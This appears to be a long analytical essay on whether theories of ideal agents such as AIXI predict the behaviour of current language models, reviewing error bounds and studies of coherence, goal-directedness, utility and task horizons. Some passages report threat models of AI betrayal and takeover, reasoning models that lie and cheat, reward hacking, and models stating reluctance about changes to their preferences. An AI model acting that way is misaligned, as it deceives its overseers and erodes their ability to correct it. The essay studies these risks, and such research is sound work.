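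An AI can also be ruthless without being close to an ideal agent. The program that paused Tetris was ruthless about not losing but very bad at almost everything else. Byrnes's argument gives a reason to fear AIs built on search, but it doesn't show how well a theory of perfect choice would predict what the early ones do.

### Systems that do some of each

Several readers doubted that imitation and search are the only options. One pointed out that people learn constantly from small surprises, which involves neither copying anyone nor pursuing a goal. Another replied that after decades of trying, no one has got any method other than imitation and search to work. That is a fair reason not to expect a third method soon, but it doesn't rule out a system that combines the two.

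A programming agent shows how such a mixture might behave. If it chose every step to maximize the chance of finishing the software, it might conclude that seizing control of the world's computers would help. An agent with well-trained habits of good programming could understand that reasoning and still keep writing code. Human experts rely on habit for much of their work and plan explicitly when they need to. Defenders of the reply say that someone else could then build a more powerful agent that searches more freely. That may be true, but the dispute is about what people will build first.

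In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes describes the behavior of current language models after pre-training as a mixture of niceness that would last, niceness that would turn to betrayal given the opportunity, and a large remainder that is incoherent or bad-tempered. Training on human ratings removes most of the remainder, but raters cannot tell the two kinds of niceness apart. Outcome-based reinforcement learning then rewards only the final result, so it favors whatever succeeds. Byrnes expects this to increase the treacherous share, but he is unsure to what extent better training could limit the damage.

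A more hopeful commenter on Byrnes's 2026 post thought it more than 50% likely that developers could keep a human-level AI's character good by training for it continually. Byrnes replied that an AI that keeps learning without people needs some standard for deciding which new ideas to keep, and that the influence of human text dwindles toward nothing as the AI learns more from that standard. The commenter then suggested permanently keeping character training at a fixed share of all training, such as 5%, though nobody knows whether that would be enough to counter the effect of the other 95%.

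Both were discussing where a mixture ends up after much more learning. The critic can agree with Byrnes about that and still expect AI to transform science while its behavior comes mostly from habit and imitation.

### What today's AIs can show

Ruthenis accepts much of what the critic believes about language models. In *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* (2023), he agrees that they contain no hidden schemer, and he thinks making them a thousand times larger, with the same training, would not produce a dangerous agent. He concludes that they are not on the way to general intelligence. The classic arguments about AI risk concern systems that can model the world and steer it toward their goals as people do, and the only known examples are people and some groups of people. Ruthenis compares drawing lessons from language models to studying gorilla brains to win a debate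 about moral philosophy.

Ruthenis also thinks that the same limit keeps these models safe and prevents them from making revolutionary discoveries, and developers are trying to remove it. He worries that a researcher will correctly conclude that current models are safe, later make a small change to their design, and not notice that the reasons for the conclusion no longer hold.

His argument works against both sides of the timing dispute. If people can learn almost nothing about the systems that matter from current models, then the inconsistency of those models doesn't support the critic, and the defenders would gain no support if next year's language models started to pursue goals with great consistency.

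Another researcher objected in the comments that "nearly no data" was an overstatement, because people can deliberately train models to have dangerous traits and study the results. The commenter also gave a 15% chance that AI could automate research and development without being able to do serious planning in a single pass through its network. Such a system would plan in written reasoning, which people might be able to read. Ruthenis conceded that the title might not have been the most accurate and agreed that people can learn something about how optimization works from current training. But he kept the narrower claim that the limits on what today's networks compute in one pass need not apply to a future general intelligence.

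The narrower claim is much easier to defend, but it makes much current evidence relevant again. His assurance about scale also applied only to the training methods of the time. Developers have since made much heavier use of outcome-based reinforcement learning, so by his reasoning the models of 2026 may be more informative than those of 2023.

### Whether anyone can test the reply

Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who run the AI company Mechanize, think arguments of this kind are insulated from evidence. Their *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) responds mainly to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They ask for a theory that makes testable predictions about earlier systems, not for a demonstration of hostile superintelligence, and they call a theory without such predictions "functionally unfalsifiable".

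Millions of people use AI every day, often in situations unlike anything in its training, and they rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a model trained to seem friendly would seem friendly whatever its goals. Barnett and colleagues reply that a coworker who brings in homemade cookies might also be hiding bad intentions, but nobody should believe the cookies are poisoned without specific evidence.

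They also reject the idea of a sharp line between AIs too weak to resist control and AIs that nobody can stop. Microsoft, for example, would be hard to shut down but could not take over the world. They expect AIs to pass through a similar middle range, where people can find problems and correct them.

*Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a forum post signed S.K., answers that essay almost paragraph by paragraph. S.K. points out that no known model could take over the world or survive without people, so even a model with hostile goals would gain nothing by trying. If that is right, pessimists and optimists should both expect the good behavior seen so far. Suppose the pessimists' theory gives a 90% chance that weak models behave well, and the optimists' theory gives 95%. Someone who started at even odds between the two theories and then saw good behavior should move to only about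 51% in favor of the optimists. The observation barely counts against the pessimists, but it doesn't support them either, so they need other evidence.

The charge would be correct if defenders called a system "agent-like enough" only after it had become dangerous, because no observation could then show that danger came before agency. To avoid this, they need a way to measure agency that doesn't depend on whether the system is dangerous.

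Soares came close to providing one in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, from November 2023. Some people were asking when those who had predicted goal-driven AI would admit that language models don't seem to want much. Soares answered that the models were also bad at long tasks, such as large and novel engineering projects, and that the two facts are related. He says an AI "wants" an outcome if it brings it about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. One critic objected that a model could give good advice on overcoming each obstacle without having a goal of its own. A defender replied that a system that pursued whatever goal its users gave it would still count as wanting things, but in a way that people could control.

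Soares admitted that his point seemed "almost tautological". Long projects are full of obstacles, so a system that completes them must be persistent in some sense, and observing that persistence is a weak test of his point. Persistence that the task doesn't require would be more informative. Researchers could check whether models that handle longer projects are also harder to redirect, or more inclined to work around a restriction when they could report it. If models that could run month-long projects stayed easy to redirect and showed no steady aims from one project to the next, the reply would be much weaker. Byrnes expects models to deceive more as developers select harder for success, which researchers could also check. He cites users' reports that the first reasoning models lied and cheated more than earlier models.

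## What a theory of the limit can say about systems far from it

The second premise of the timing argument is that theories of ideal agents are a poor guide to systems short of the agency threshold. The sorting example shows how that can happen, but studying a limit can also yield results that hold long before anything reaches it. Mathematicians may learn how fast something converges, how well any system could do, or exactly where an idealization fails. Engineers may also get design ideas from studying the limit. AIXI combines an ideal predictor with an ideal planner, and researchers know much more about how the predictor behaves before the limit than about how the planner does.

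### A guarantee that holds from the first prediction

The predictor is older than AIXI. Ray Solomonoff proposed it in 1964, and 14 years later he proved a cap on its total error. Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, states the result for sequences of 0s and 1s. The source of the sequence might be a fixed rule, or a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. Before each bit, the predictor gives a probability that the bit will be 1. Its squared error is the square of the gap between this probability and the true one, so answering 50% when the truth is 70% gives 0.2² = 0.04. The expected squared errors, added up over all time, satisfy

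$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}\left[(p_t - q_t)^2\right] \le \frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu)$$

where *p_t* is the predictor's probability at step *t*, *q_t* is the true probability, and *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program for the true source μ. A constant that depends on the programming language also enters, and the figures below leave it out.

The proof relies on the weight that the predictor initially gives the true source, which is about 2 to the power −*K*. The predictor therefore gives any sequence at least that fraction of the probability that the true source gives it. Log loss is a penalty of 1 bit for giving a 50% chance to what then happens, 2 bits for 25%, 3 bits for 12.5% and so on. Over the whole sequence, the predictor's log loss is at most *K* bits more than that of someone who knows the source. Each unit of squared error adds at least 2/ln 2, or about 2.9, bits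 of extra log loss, so the total squared error can't exceed *K* divided by 2.9.

| Shortest program for the source | Most total squared error, over all time | Bits before the cap beats always answering 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 bits | about 347 | about 1,400 |
| 1 million bits | about 347,000 | about 1.4 million |
| 1 billion bits | about 347 million | about 1.4 billion |

The last column compares the cap with the error of a predictor that learns nothing and always answers 50%. That predictor is never off by more than one half, so its squared error is at most 0.25 per bit. When *K* is a billion bits, the theorem still holds at every step, but for the first 1.4 billion steps it doesn't guarantee a lower error than that.

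Whether 1.4 billion steps is a long time depends on how much data there is. Genewein and colleagues mention text collections of three trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Even if each token were only one bit, the ideal predictor's average squared error over such a collection would be at most about 0.0001. So the early stretch could be short by the standards of modern training if *K* is around a billion bits, but nobody knows what *K* is for the world's text.

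We also can't tell from the cap when the errors will come. A short program can print a trillion 0s and then 1s forever. Its *K* is small, but the predictor will almost certainly be badly wrong at the switch. Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, note that nobody can make useful statements about accuracy at a particular step, because the predictor has to cover every computable source. For a simple source such as repeated coin tosses, by contrast, the error typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of tosses.

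Chernov and his co-authors improved the guarantee for a predictor that has already seen some data. Their example is a sequence that repeats one picture, 512 by 512 pixels with 24 bits of color per pixel. If the picture is random noise, describing it takes about 6.3 million bits, so Solomonoff's theorem allows millions of errors. But anyone who had seen the picture three times would expect it again. The newer bound replaces *K* with the length of the shortest program for someone who already has the data so far, plus a term for the amount of data. After one picture, there is almost nothing left to describe, so the bound falls to a constant that doesn't depend on the picture.

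This version is closer to a deployed AI, which has already learned from a huge amount of text. The AI's future errors would depend on how much of a new task the training data leaves unexplained, which no one can calculate either.

### A predictor that is only nearly ideal

These theorems are about an ideal predictor that no computer can run, and a trained network is at best an approximation of it. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) asked how much of the guarantee still holds for such an approximation. They measure how far the approximation falls short of the ideal by η (eta), its average extra log loss over a whole sequence when sources occur as often as the ideal predictor expects.

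On average, the extra squared error is at most 0.69η, so an approximation that loses η = 0.01 bits adds less than 0.01. But for a single source with a *K*-bit program, the extra error can be as large as η × 2^*K*, up to a constant factor. With η = 0.01, this is about 10,000 for some sources with 20-bit programs. For some sources with 1,000-bit programs, it has about 300 digits, while the ideal predictor's total error is at most 347.

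For example, suppose the ideal predictor assigns a one-in-a-million chance to a certain opening string. An approximation matches the ideal everywhere except after that opening, where it predicts 50% for each of the next 10,000 bits. Each of these predictions adds at most 1 bit of log loss, but the opening is so rare that the average total increase is at most 0.01 bits. If a source always starts with that string, however, the approximation makes all 10,000 of these predictions.

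Li and Teng think this helps explain why language models can have excellent average scores and still do badly on unusual tasks. They also derive a remedy, which is to give a rare family of tasks a fixed share of the training data. The penalty for that family then depends on the share rather than on how rare the tasks were originally. With a share of 1%, η is multiplied by about 100. Developers could think of training on rare tasks without the theorem, but it estimates how much that training helps. The result applies to imperfect systems even though it came from the theory of a perfect one, so such a theory can tell us something about systems that haven't reached the limit.

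To apply the result, a developer would need to know η, which compares a real network with something uncomputable. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, points out that low training loss does not establish that η is small. Suwandi also shows that no single computable predictor can keep η below a fixed cap as sequences grow indefinitely. None of these bounds, Suwandi writes, explains the behavior of a trained network.

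### Theory from above, trends from below

Genewein and colleagues propose approaching superintelligence from two directions. Researchers can extrapolate up from current systems, though superintelligence may turn out to be very different. They can also work down from AIXI, treating it as a ceiling. For example, no predictor needs less data to learn than Solomonoff's, averaged over all computable sources with more weight on simpler ones. Physics adds other ceilings, such as the speed of light and the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information.

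AIXI has been compared to thermodynamics, which doesn't directly translate into a recipe for a modern combustion engine. The comparison is fair to both sides of the dispute. Thermodynamics shows that no engine running between 600 and 300 kelvin can turn more than half of its heat into work, and this limit applied even to the crudest steam engine. But an engineer can measure the two temperatures and see how far an engine falls short of the limit, while no one can measure how far a language model falls short of AIXI.

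A theoretical limit on capability may also be too high to matter. Even a superintelligence won't play provably perfect chess, because it can't search the complete tree of moves, but it could still beat everyone by using good shortcuts. Genewein and colleagues therefore call such negative results "somewhat vacuous in practice". More useful results would identify problems that are hard to solve even approximately, but for many problems we may have to find an approximation and run it to learn how good it is. Genewein and colleagues suggest predicting capabilities mainly by experiment, with theory in support.

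The DeepMind group also draws a more encouraging argument from the theory. If pre-training on text is a limited form of universal prediction, more computing power and data should keep bringing it closer to the ideal, and no basic theoretical obstacle would prevent current methods from leading to superintelligence. The group calls this argument incomplete and inconclusive. Today's models still have trouble learning continually, handling very long tasks and planning robustly, and nobody fully understands the limits of the methods that produced them.

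The warning that superintelligence may come before a unified theory raises a more serious problem for agent foundations than the timing argument does, because researchers could then still be unable to connect the theory to AI systems even when those systems are well past human level.

### AIXI as a limit point

Cole Wyeth of the University of Waterloo, a co-author of the DeepMind report, has defended AIXI against many criticisms. One is that AIXI has unlimited time to think, so it is never unsure about the consequences of what it knows. A real reasoner may know all the rules of arithmetic and still not know whether a 300-digit number is prime. Wyeth thinks this criticism is probably correct, but he considers AIXI valuable as a "limit point" for systems with limited computing power. He doubts that the specific way a system copes with this constraint will be essential to understanding early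 superintelligences.

Someone who accepts the timing argument could agree with all of this. Wyeth's claim is about early superintelligences, and AI may automate research or cause a catastrophe before it becomes superintelligent. Until then, how a system handles limited computing power could matter a great deal, since that may determine whether it imitates people or plans.

Wyeth makes two larger concessions, the first being that the original AIXI model does not cover self-improvement. He thinks the problem of making self-improvement safe comes after that of building a modestly superhuman AI that shares human values. A commenter objected that this skips the human level, at which teams of AI engineers could design their own successors. If AI research is automated that way, AIXI does not help explain one of the main developments before AI reaches the limit.

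He also concedes that AIXI treats itself as separate from the world. He hopes that a small modification will fix this, and thinks that researchers who find a flaw in the model should work out precisely where it lies. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, do this for a variant called joint AIXI, which predicts its own actions and its observations as a single sequence.

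Wyeth and Hutter consider an environment that repeats each action back to the agent. They prove that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's predictor never becomes permanently confident of this simple rule, which ordinary AIXI does learn. The proof lets an adversary pick the actions, however, and joint AIXI might never choose such a sequence itself. Rescaling the probabilities so that they always add up to one solves the problem for every deterministic environment. Whether anything similar works for environments with an element of chance is an open question. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which develops another theory of agents inside their world, notes that Wyeth and Hutter meant joint AIXI to illustrate the difficulty, not to solve it.

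The result has some bearing on real systems, because a language model trained on whole transcripts also learns to predict both sides of an interaction as one sequence. Suwandi cites Wyeth and Hutter as a reason not to assume that such a model has the guarantees of a predictor that treats actions as free choices.

Another commenter told Wyeth that proofs about AIXI do not automatically apply to its approximations, and each approximation needs its own theorems. Wyeth agreed this was a good point. Li and Teng provide such theorems for prediction, and Suwandi extends them to agents that act.

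### Good prediction without good planning

An agent's choices determine which predictions it will need, which creates a problem that a pure predictor does not have. In Suwandi's simplest example, an agent chooses once between two actions. The safe one earns 1 point half of the time. The other earns 1 point nine times out of ten, but under the agent's model the chance is only one in ten. If only the safe action appears in the training data, the model's predictions match the ideal exactly on all the training data. The agent then plans perfectly with this model, picks the safe action and scores 0.4 points less on average than it would have with the other action.

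Planning can also lead a system to the cases its model gets wrong. Suppose, in another of Suwandi's examples, that there are 20 switches. Every setting yields a reward half of the time, except all-off, which yields one only a quarter of the time. The model is right about every other setting but predicts that all-off yields a reward three quarters of the time. If the training data come from setting the switches at random, all-off appears about once in a million tries, and the error adds less than a millionth of a bit to the average log loss. But a perfect planner using this model will turn all the switches off every time and get a reward half as often as someone who sets them at random.

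The same difficulty affects safety designs that come from the theory of ideal agents. For example, Golden Handcuffs, which Aram Ebtekar and Michael Cohen proposed in 2026, is an AIXI-like agent that allows for the possibility of a very large loss and hands control to a mentor when the estimated value of its best plan falls below a threshold. Suwandi works out how an approximate model affects this handover. If results can range from −9 to 1, and the model's probabilities for the results of any plan may be off by two percentage points, the agent's estimate of a plan's value could be wrong by 10 × 0.02 = 0.2. Raising the threshold by 0.2 then ensures that the agent never misses a handover that the ideal agent would have made.

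This is a concrete instruction for building an imperfect agent, but it protects only the decision to hand over to the mentor. Suppose two possible worlds are equally likely, and each of two actions succeeds in a different world and fails in the other. An ideal agent has no reason to prefer either action, so even a tiny error in a learned model can change which one the learned agent picks. In one of the worlds, the ideal agent would then succeed and the learned agent would fail, and neither would call the mentor.

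A system can therefore be close to the ideal in some respects and far from it in others. It might match AIXI closely in predicting familiar data but not in predicting the results of actions nobody has tried. It can also be far from the ideal in planning, or in understanding that it is part of the world. A chess program plans well within the rules it was given but can't predict anything else. A language model fresh from pre-training is nearly the opposite, since it predicts a wide range of text but plans poorly. Averaging performance into a single Legg–Hutter score would hide these differences. Genewein and colleagues add that AIXI is a learning method, so it is fair to compare it with a network's design and training procedure, or to compare a finished model with an AIXI that has seen the same training data.

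Prediction and planning may be less separate than this suggests. Genewein and colleagues cite work showing that the predictor could in principle do most of what AIXI does. One such design, Self-AIXI, predicts its own behavior as well as the world's. Wyeth and Hutter describe it as planning only one step ahead. An AI that had learned to predict very skilled behavior might likewise need little explicit search.

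The agency threshold is mostly about how a system chooses, while the best guarantees are about how it predicts. Theory may therefore help people anticipate which rare tasks an AI will get wrong well before it helps them anticipate what the AI will do when it has a choice. The critic's second premise is weak when the goal is to anticipate errors and much stronger when the goal is to anticipate choices, which matters most to people worried about an AI seizing power.

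## How far today's systems are from ideal agents

No one can measure how far a language model is from AIXI, but researchers can test models for properties that an ideal agent would have. An ideal agent would use all its relevant abilities to pursue its goals, and its preferences would never be circular. If it made a mistake, it would usually make the same one each time it faced the same problem with the same information. Since 2025, several groups have tested language models for these properties, and others have measured the length of tasks that models can complete. Models are becoming more agent-like by only some of these measures.

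### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) compares the mistakes models make when given the same problem many times. A model that makes the same mistake every time might be pursuing the wrong goal, but a single wrong goal is a less likely explanation if its mistakes vary.

They separate the two kinds of error with a standard tool from statistics. Suppose the right answer to a question is 10, and a model answers 11 half the time and 13 the other half. Its average answer is 12, which is off by 2, so its squared bias is 4. Each answer is 1 away from the average, so its variance is 1. The two add up to 5, which is also the average squared error of the individual answers. Error-incoherence is the share of the total that comes from variance, in this case one fifth. Over a whole set of questions, numbered by *i*, the formula is

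$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i \left(\text{bias}_i^2 + \text{variance}_i\right)}$$

A score of 0 means that all of the model's errors are consistent, and a score of 1 means that none are. The score does not depend on how large the total error is, which can produce surprising comparisons:

| | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
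| Model A | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Model B | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

Model B has a quarter of Model A's error and lower variance, but its incoherence score is much higher because it has almost no bias.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench) and questions about a model's attitudes to matters such as its own survival. For the software repairs, they recorded which automatic tests each attempt passed.

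In all of these settings, error-incoherence was higher where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take more reasoning, so this could have been an effect of difficulty. To check, the researchers divided the attempts at each science question and each software repair into longer and shorter ones. The longer attempts were still markedly more incoherent, although the two groups were about equally successful. But giving models a larger budget for reasoning slightly reduced error-incoherence in all of them except Sonnet 4, perhaps because a model with more room to reason can go back and correct itself.

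Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on every group of general-knowledge questions. On the easy questions, their remaining errors were also more consistent. On the hardest ones, consistency stayed the same or fell as model size increased, though this trend was noisy.

In a more artificial experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate an optimizer, a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface, in this case one shaped like a long, narrow bowl. Each network read its current position as a string of digits and predicted the next step. Larger networks ended up closer to the bottom, but their bias shrank much faster than their variance, meaning that greater size improved their ability to head for the right place more than their ability to reach it reliably.

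Averaging several attempts reduces the inconsistency. With o4-mini on the science questions, combining *E* attempts cut the variance to about 1/*E* of the original and did not change the bias. In the example above, averaging four attempts would reduce model B's error from 0.10 to 0.04, but model A's only from 0.40 to 0.325. Averaging works when people can run the same problem again from the beginning, but it can't undo an agent's mistake once the agent has sent an email or deleted a file.

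The study seems to support the critic of agent foundations. If AI fails mostly through inconsistency, its failures may look like industrial accidents. Hägele and colleagues imagine an AI that is supposed to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, causing a meltdown. They conclude that researchers should worry relatively more about flawed training goals and reward hacking, and less about restraining a perfect optimizer.

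### What the incoherence score leaves out

The LessWrong writer RobertM argued in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that the score has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. A model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million would score as extremely incoherent despite almost never being wrong. A broken program that gives the same answer to every question would score as perfectly coherent.

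RobertM also thought the paper overstated its results on size, because larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones in most of the experiments. In one set of tests on Google's Gemma 3 models, error-incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest group. The objection to the optimizer experiment is that the small networks were biased because they couldn't follow the path, not because they had the wrong goals, so a larger network that loses this bias has only become more capable.

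A more theoretical dispute concerned why anyone should expect incoherence. Hägele and colleagues point out that only a vanishingly small share of all systems that change over time according to some rule optimize a fixed goal. RobertM used a passage written by Claude Opus 4.5 to reply that systems that produce grammatical English are just as rare, yet language models produce it because training is not a random search. This refutes the argument from rarity, but it doesn't show how much training is needed to produce an optimizer.

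The researchers accepted part of the criticism. They agreed that "coherence" was a confusing name for what they had measured, and that some of their writing overstated what the results imply for alignment, especially for superintelligence. They said "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name, and the paper now uses "error-incoherence". They also mentioned two kinds of coherence they had not studied: how few errors a model makes, and whether the errors within a single attempt are consistent with one another.

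Errors within a single run matter a great deal for safety. Suppose a model adopted a different wrong goal in each run and pursued it steadily to the end. It would score as highly incoherent because its mistakes would vary between runs, even though in every run it behaved like an agent with a bad goal. The measure also requires a known right answer, which, as Hägele and colleagues acknowledge, limits what researchers can learn from it about hidden goals.

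These objections don't undermine the finding about longer tasks, and RobertM accepted that the paper could have honestly reported it. The finding shows that the models of mid-2025 often failed unpredictably on long tasks, which makes those failures harder to predict from a theory of ideal choice. The results on model size are much weaker evidence that models will keep failing unpredictably as they improve.

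### Using the abilities a model has

A model may fail at a task because it can't do it or because it doesn't try hard enough. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to tell these apart. The group, which included Rohin Shah, defined goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and abilities to achieve a given goal. They scored it as

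$$GD = \frac{R_{\text{actual}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{full}} - R_{\text{random}}}$$

where *R*_actual is the model's average result, *R*_random is the result of acting at random, and *R*_full is what the model would achieve if it made full use of its abilities.

In one test of goal-directedness, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement is a little off. With five blocks to choose from, a random pair averages 15 cm and the best pair averages 17.5 cm. Suppose a model measures well enough to average 17.4 cm, but its towers average only 16.8 cm. It gains 1.8 cm over random choice when it could have gained 2.4 cm, so its goal-directedness is 1.8/2.4 = 0.75. A model that measured less accurately, and could average at most 16.8 cm, would score 1 for the same towers.

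To estimate *R*_full, Everitt and colleagues asked each model only to measure the height of a single block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size but always chose the best pair by its own estimates. Other tasks were to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, or to build the towers despite random accidents and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia.

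Most of the eight models tested in March and April 2025 fell short of full goal-directedness, and every one took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor tower without taking them. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not nearly enough to close the gap.

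The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, and in much the same order when Everitt and colleagues knocked down a half-built tower to see whether the model would start again. This suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. It is also distinct from ability. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement when that was its only job, but no better than other models when it also had to plan the arrangement. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the newest models in the group, came closest to a full score. This hints that the gap was closing, but two models are weak evidence of a trend.

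The score could be too high if a model also falls short of its abilities on the simple tasks used to measure them. It could be too low if training has given the model other aims that compete with its instructions, such as keeping answers short. An ideal agent with a strong preference for short answers might well stop after one measurement. Everitt and colleagues also had to leave out reasoning models, which have since become standard, because they kept inventing replies from the environment instead of waiting for them.

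Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested a reasoning model, the small open-weight GPT-OSS-20B. The model had to navigate mazes laid out as text, one step at a time. It took more wrong steps in larger and more crowded mazes, but rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference. When it needed a key to get through a door, it fetched the key and reached the goal in every run.

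Removing the door made the key useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong steps were toward the key. This looks like a habit, perhaps from training text in which keys are meant to be collected, although the experiment doesn't identify the cause. An agent that cared only about reaching the goal quickly wouldn't take a detour to get the key.

Arghal and colleagues also trained simple programs, called probes, to work out from the model's internal activity where it located itself and the goal. The probes recovered a rough map of the maze, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with that map. Some of its apparently aimless steps may therefore have been sensible moves based on a faulty map. In terms of expected utility theory, the fault would lie in the model's credences, not in how it chose. Behavior alone often can't show which of the two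 is at fault, and a model with some other goal might also behave well in a test because doing so serves that goal.

### Preferences that fit a utility function

The study most favorable to defenders of the theory is *Utility Engineering* (2025), in which Mazeika, Yin and colleagues repeatedly asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The 500 possible outcomes included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The largest models had circular preferences in fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes, compared with the 25% expected from someone who answered by tossing a coin.

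Mazeika and colleagues also fitted a utility function to each model's answers. Because a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, they gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ². To predict a choice between outcomes *x* and *y*, they divide the gap between the two averages by the combined spread:

$$d = \frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}$$

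The chance that the model prefers *x* is Φ(*d*), where Φ is the cumulative bell curve, which turns the distance *d* into a probability. For example, if *x* is ahead by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time. The fitted functions predicted larger models' choices more accurately than smaller models' choices.

Larger models also came closer to expected utility theory, in that the utility they assigned to a gamble, such as a 50% chance of $100, was nearer to the average utility of its possible results. They tended to value a situation by what it was likely to lead to, as an agent that plans ahead would.

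These results come from asking models which outcomes they prefer. To test whether the same preferences guide a model's other answers, Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting from a particular museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time, far more often than they would by guessing among many paintings. This result is among the closest in this area to a direct test of the agency threshold, because it applies a utility function from one setting to choices in another. But the function failed to predict more than a third of the answers, and choosing a painting is much simpler than carrying out a project.

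The method may make models look more consistent than they are. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question with the options in both orders and pooled the answers, so a model that always picked the first option would appear indifferent between the two outcomes. Pooling is reasonable for finding an underlying ranking, but it hides the effect of option order, which matters for predicting a single answer.

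A consistent ranking could also come from imitation. Larger models tend to have similar utilities, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because the models learned from much of the same text. A model that has learned which outcomes people generally prefer could rank them consistently without pursuing any of them. Under expected utility theory, the ranking can come from any source, but the model must act on it.

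One result goes against the trend toward the ideal. When Mazeika and colleagues offered models $1,000 now or a larger sum later, larger models' answers fitted a hyperbolic curve better than smaller models' answers did. People's choices often fit such a curve too. On it, the value of a sum falls quickly over the first few months of waiting and more slowly after that. Suppose an agent divides any sum by 1 plus a quarter of the number of months it has to wait. It would take $1,000 today over $1,500 in six months, which is worth only $600 to it now. But it would choose $1,500 in 30 months over $1,000 in 24, because these are worth about $176 and $143 to it now. Two years later, it would face the first choice again and switch to the $1,000. An ideal agent with stable goals doesn't make plans it can expect to abandon. The curve implies that models would reverse their choices like this, but Mazeika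 and colleagues did not test whether they do.

Larger models also gave less favorable responses about future changes to their own preferences. One would generally expect agents with fixed goals to resist such changes. But the result comes from stated preferences, and Mazeika and colleagues caution that it does not show models resisting anyone's attempts to change them.

### Longer tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task a model can complete. One reason, according to its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), is that AI agents often seemed to have the knowledge and skill for each step but had trouble stringing many steps together.

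METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures a model's time horizon. METR pays skilled people to do a range of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and records how long they take. It then runs each model on the tasks, usually six times, and fits a curve that predicts the model's success rate from the time a task takes people. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted success rate is 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a person two hours, though the model often finishes them several times faster.

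Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours, though the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

The interval was so wide because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the newest models. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks, 31 of them were at least eight hours long, and it had timed people on only five of those. In May 2026 METR warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable. The overall trend is more reliable than any single figure. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied the assumptions about how long people take to complete the tasks and found that the doubling time always changed by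 less than 10%, but that a plausible systematic error could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

Increasing task length by the same factor does not always increase difficulty by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI barely changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

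A model's horizon can grow just because it makes fewer mistakes, so a long horizon doesn't prove that the model can hold on to a goal. Suppose a task is a chain of steps and one failure ruins the whole task. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the chance of finishing drops to one half after about 69 steps. With 99.9% success per step, that takes about 693 steps, so the horizon grows tenfold with no change in how the model pursues its goals. METR's longer tasks do require more than avoiding mistakes. Its typical example is debugging a complex system in which every repair reveals a new problem, so a successful model has to recover from setbacks, which broadly fits Nate Soares's account of "wanting".

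A horizon at a higher success rate may not be a better test of consistency. METR (2026) warns that its 80% horizon is not fully independent of its 50% horizon, because both come from the same simple curve. If a model gets better at very long tasks, the curve can flatten and the model's estimated 80% horizon can fall.

Most of METR's tasks also have a clear goal and an automatic check. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that only 14 tasks then fell in the range that mattered most, and that developers were training their models on similar cybersecurity and machine-learning problems. A model might do well on these tasks and still do poorly on work without clear instructions.

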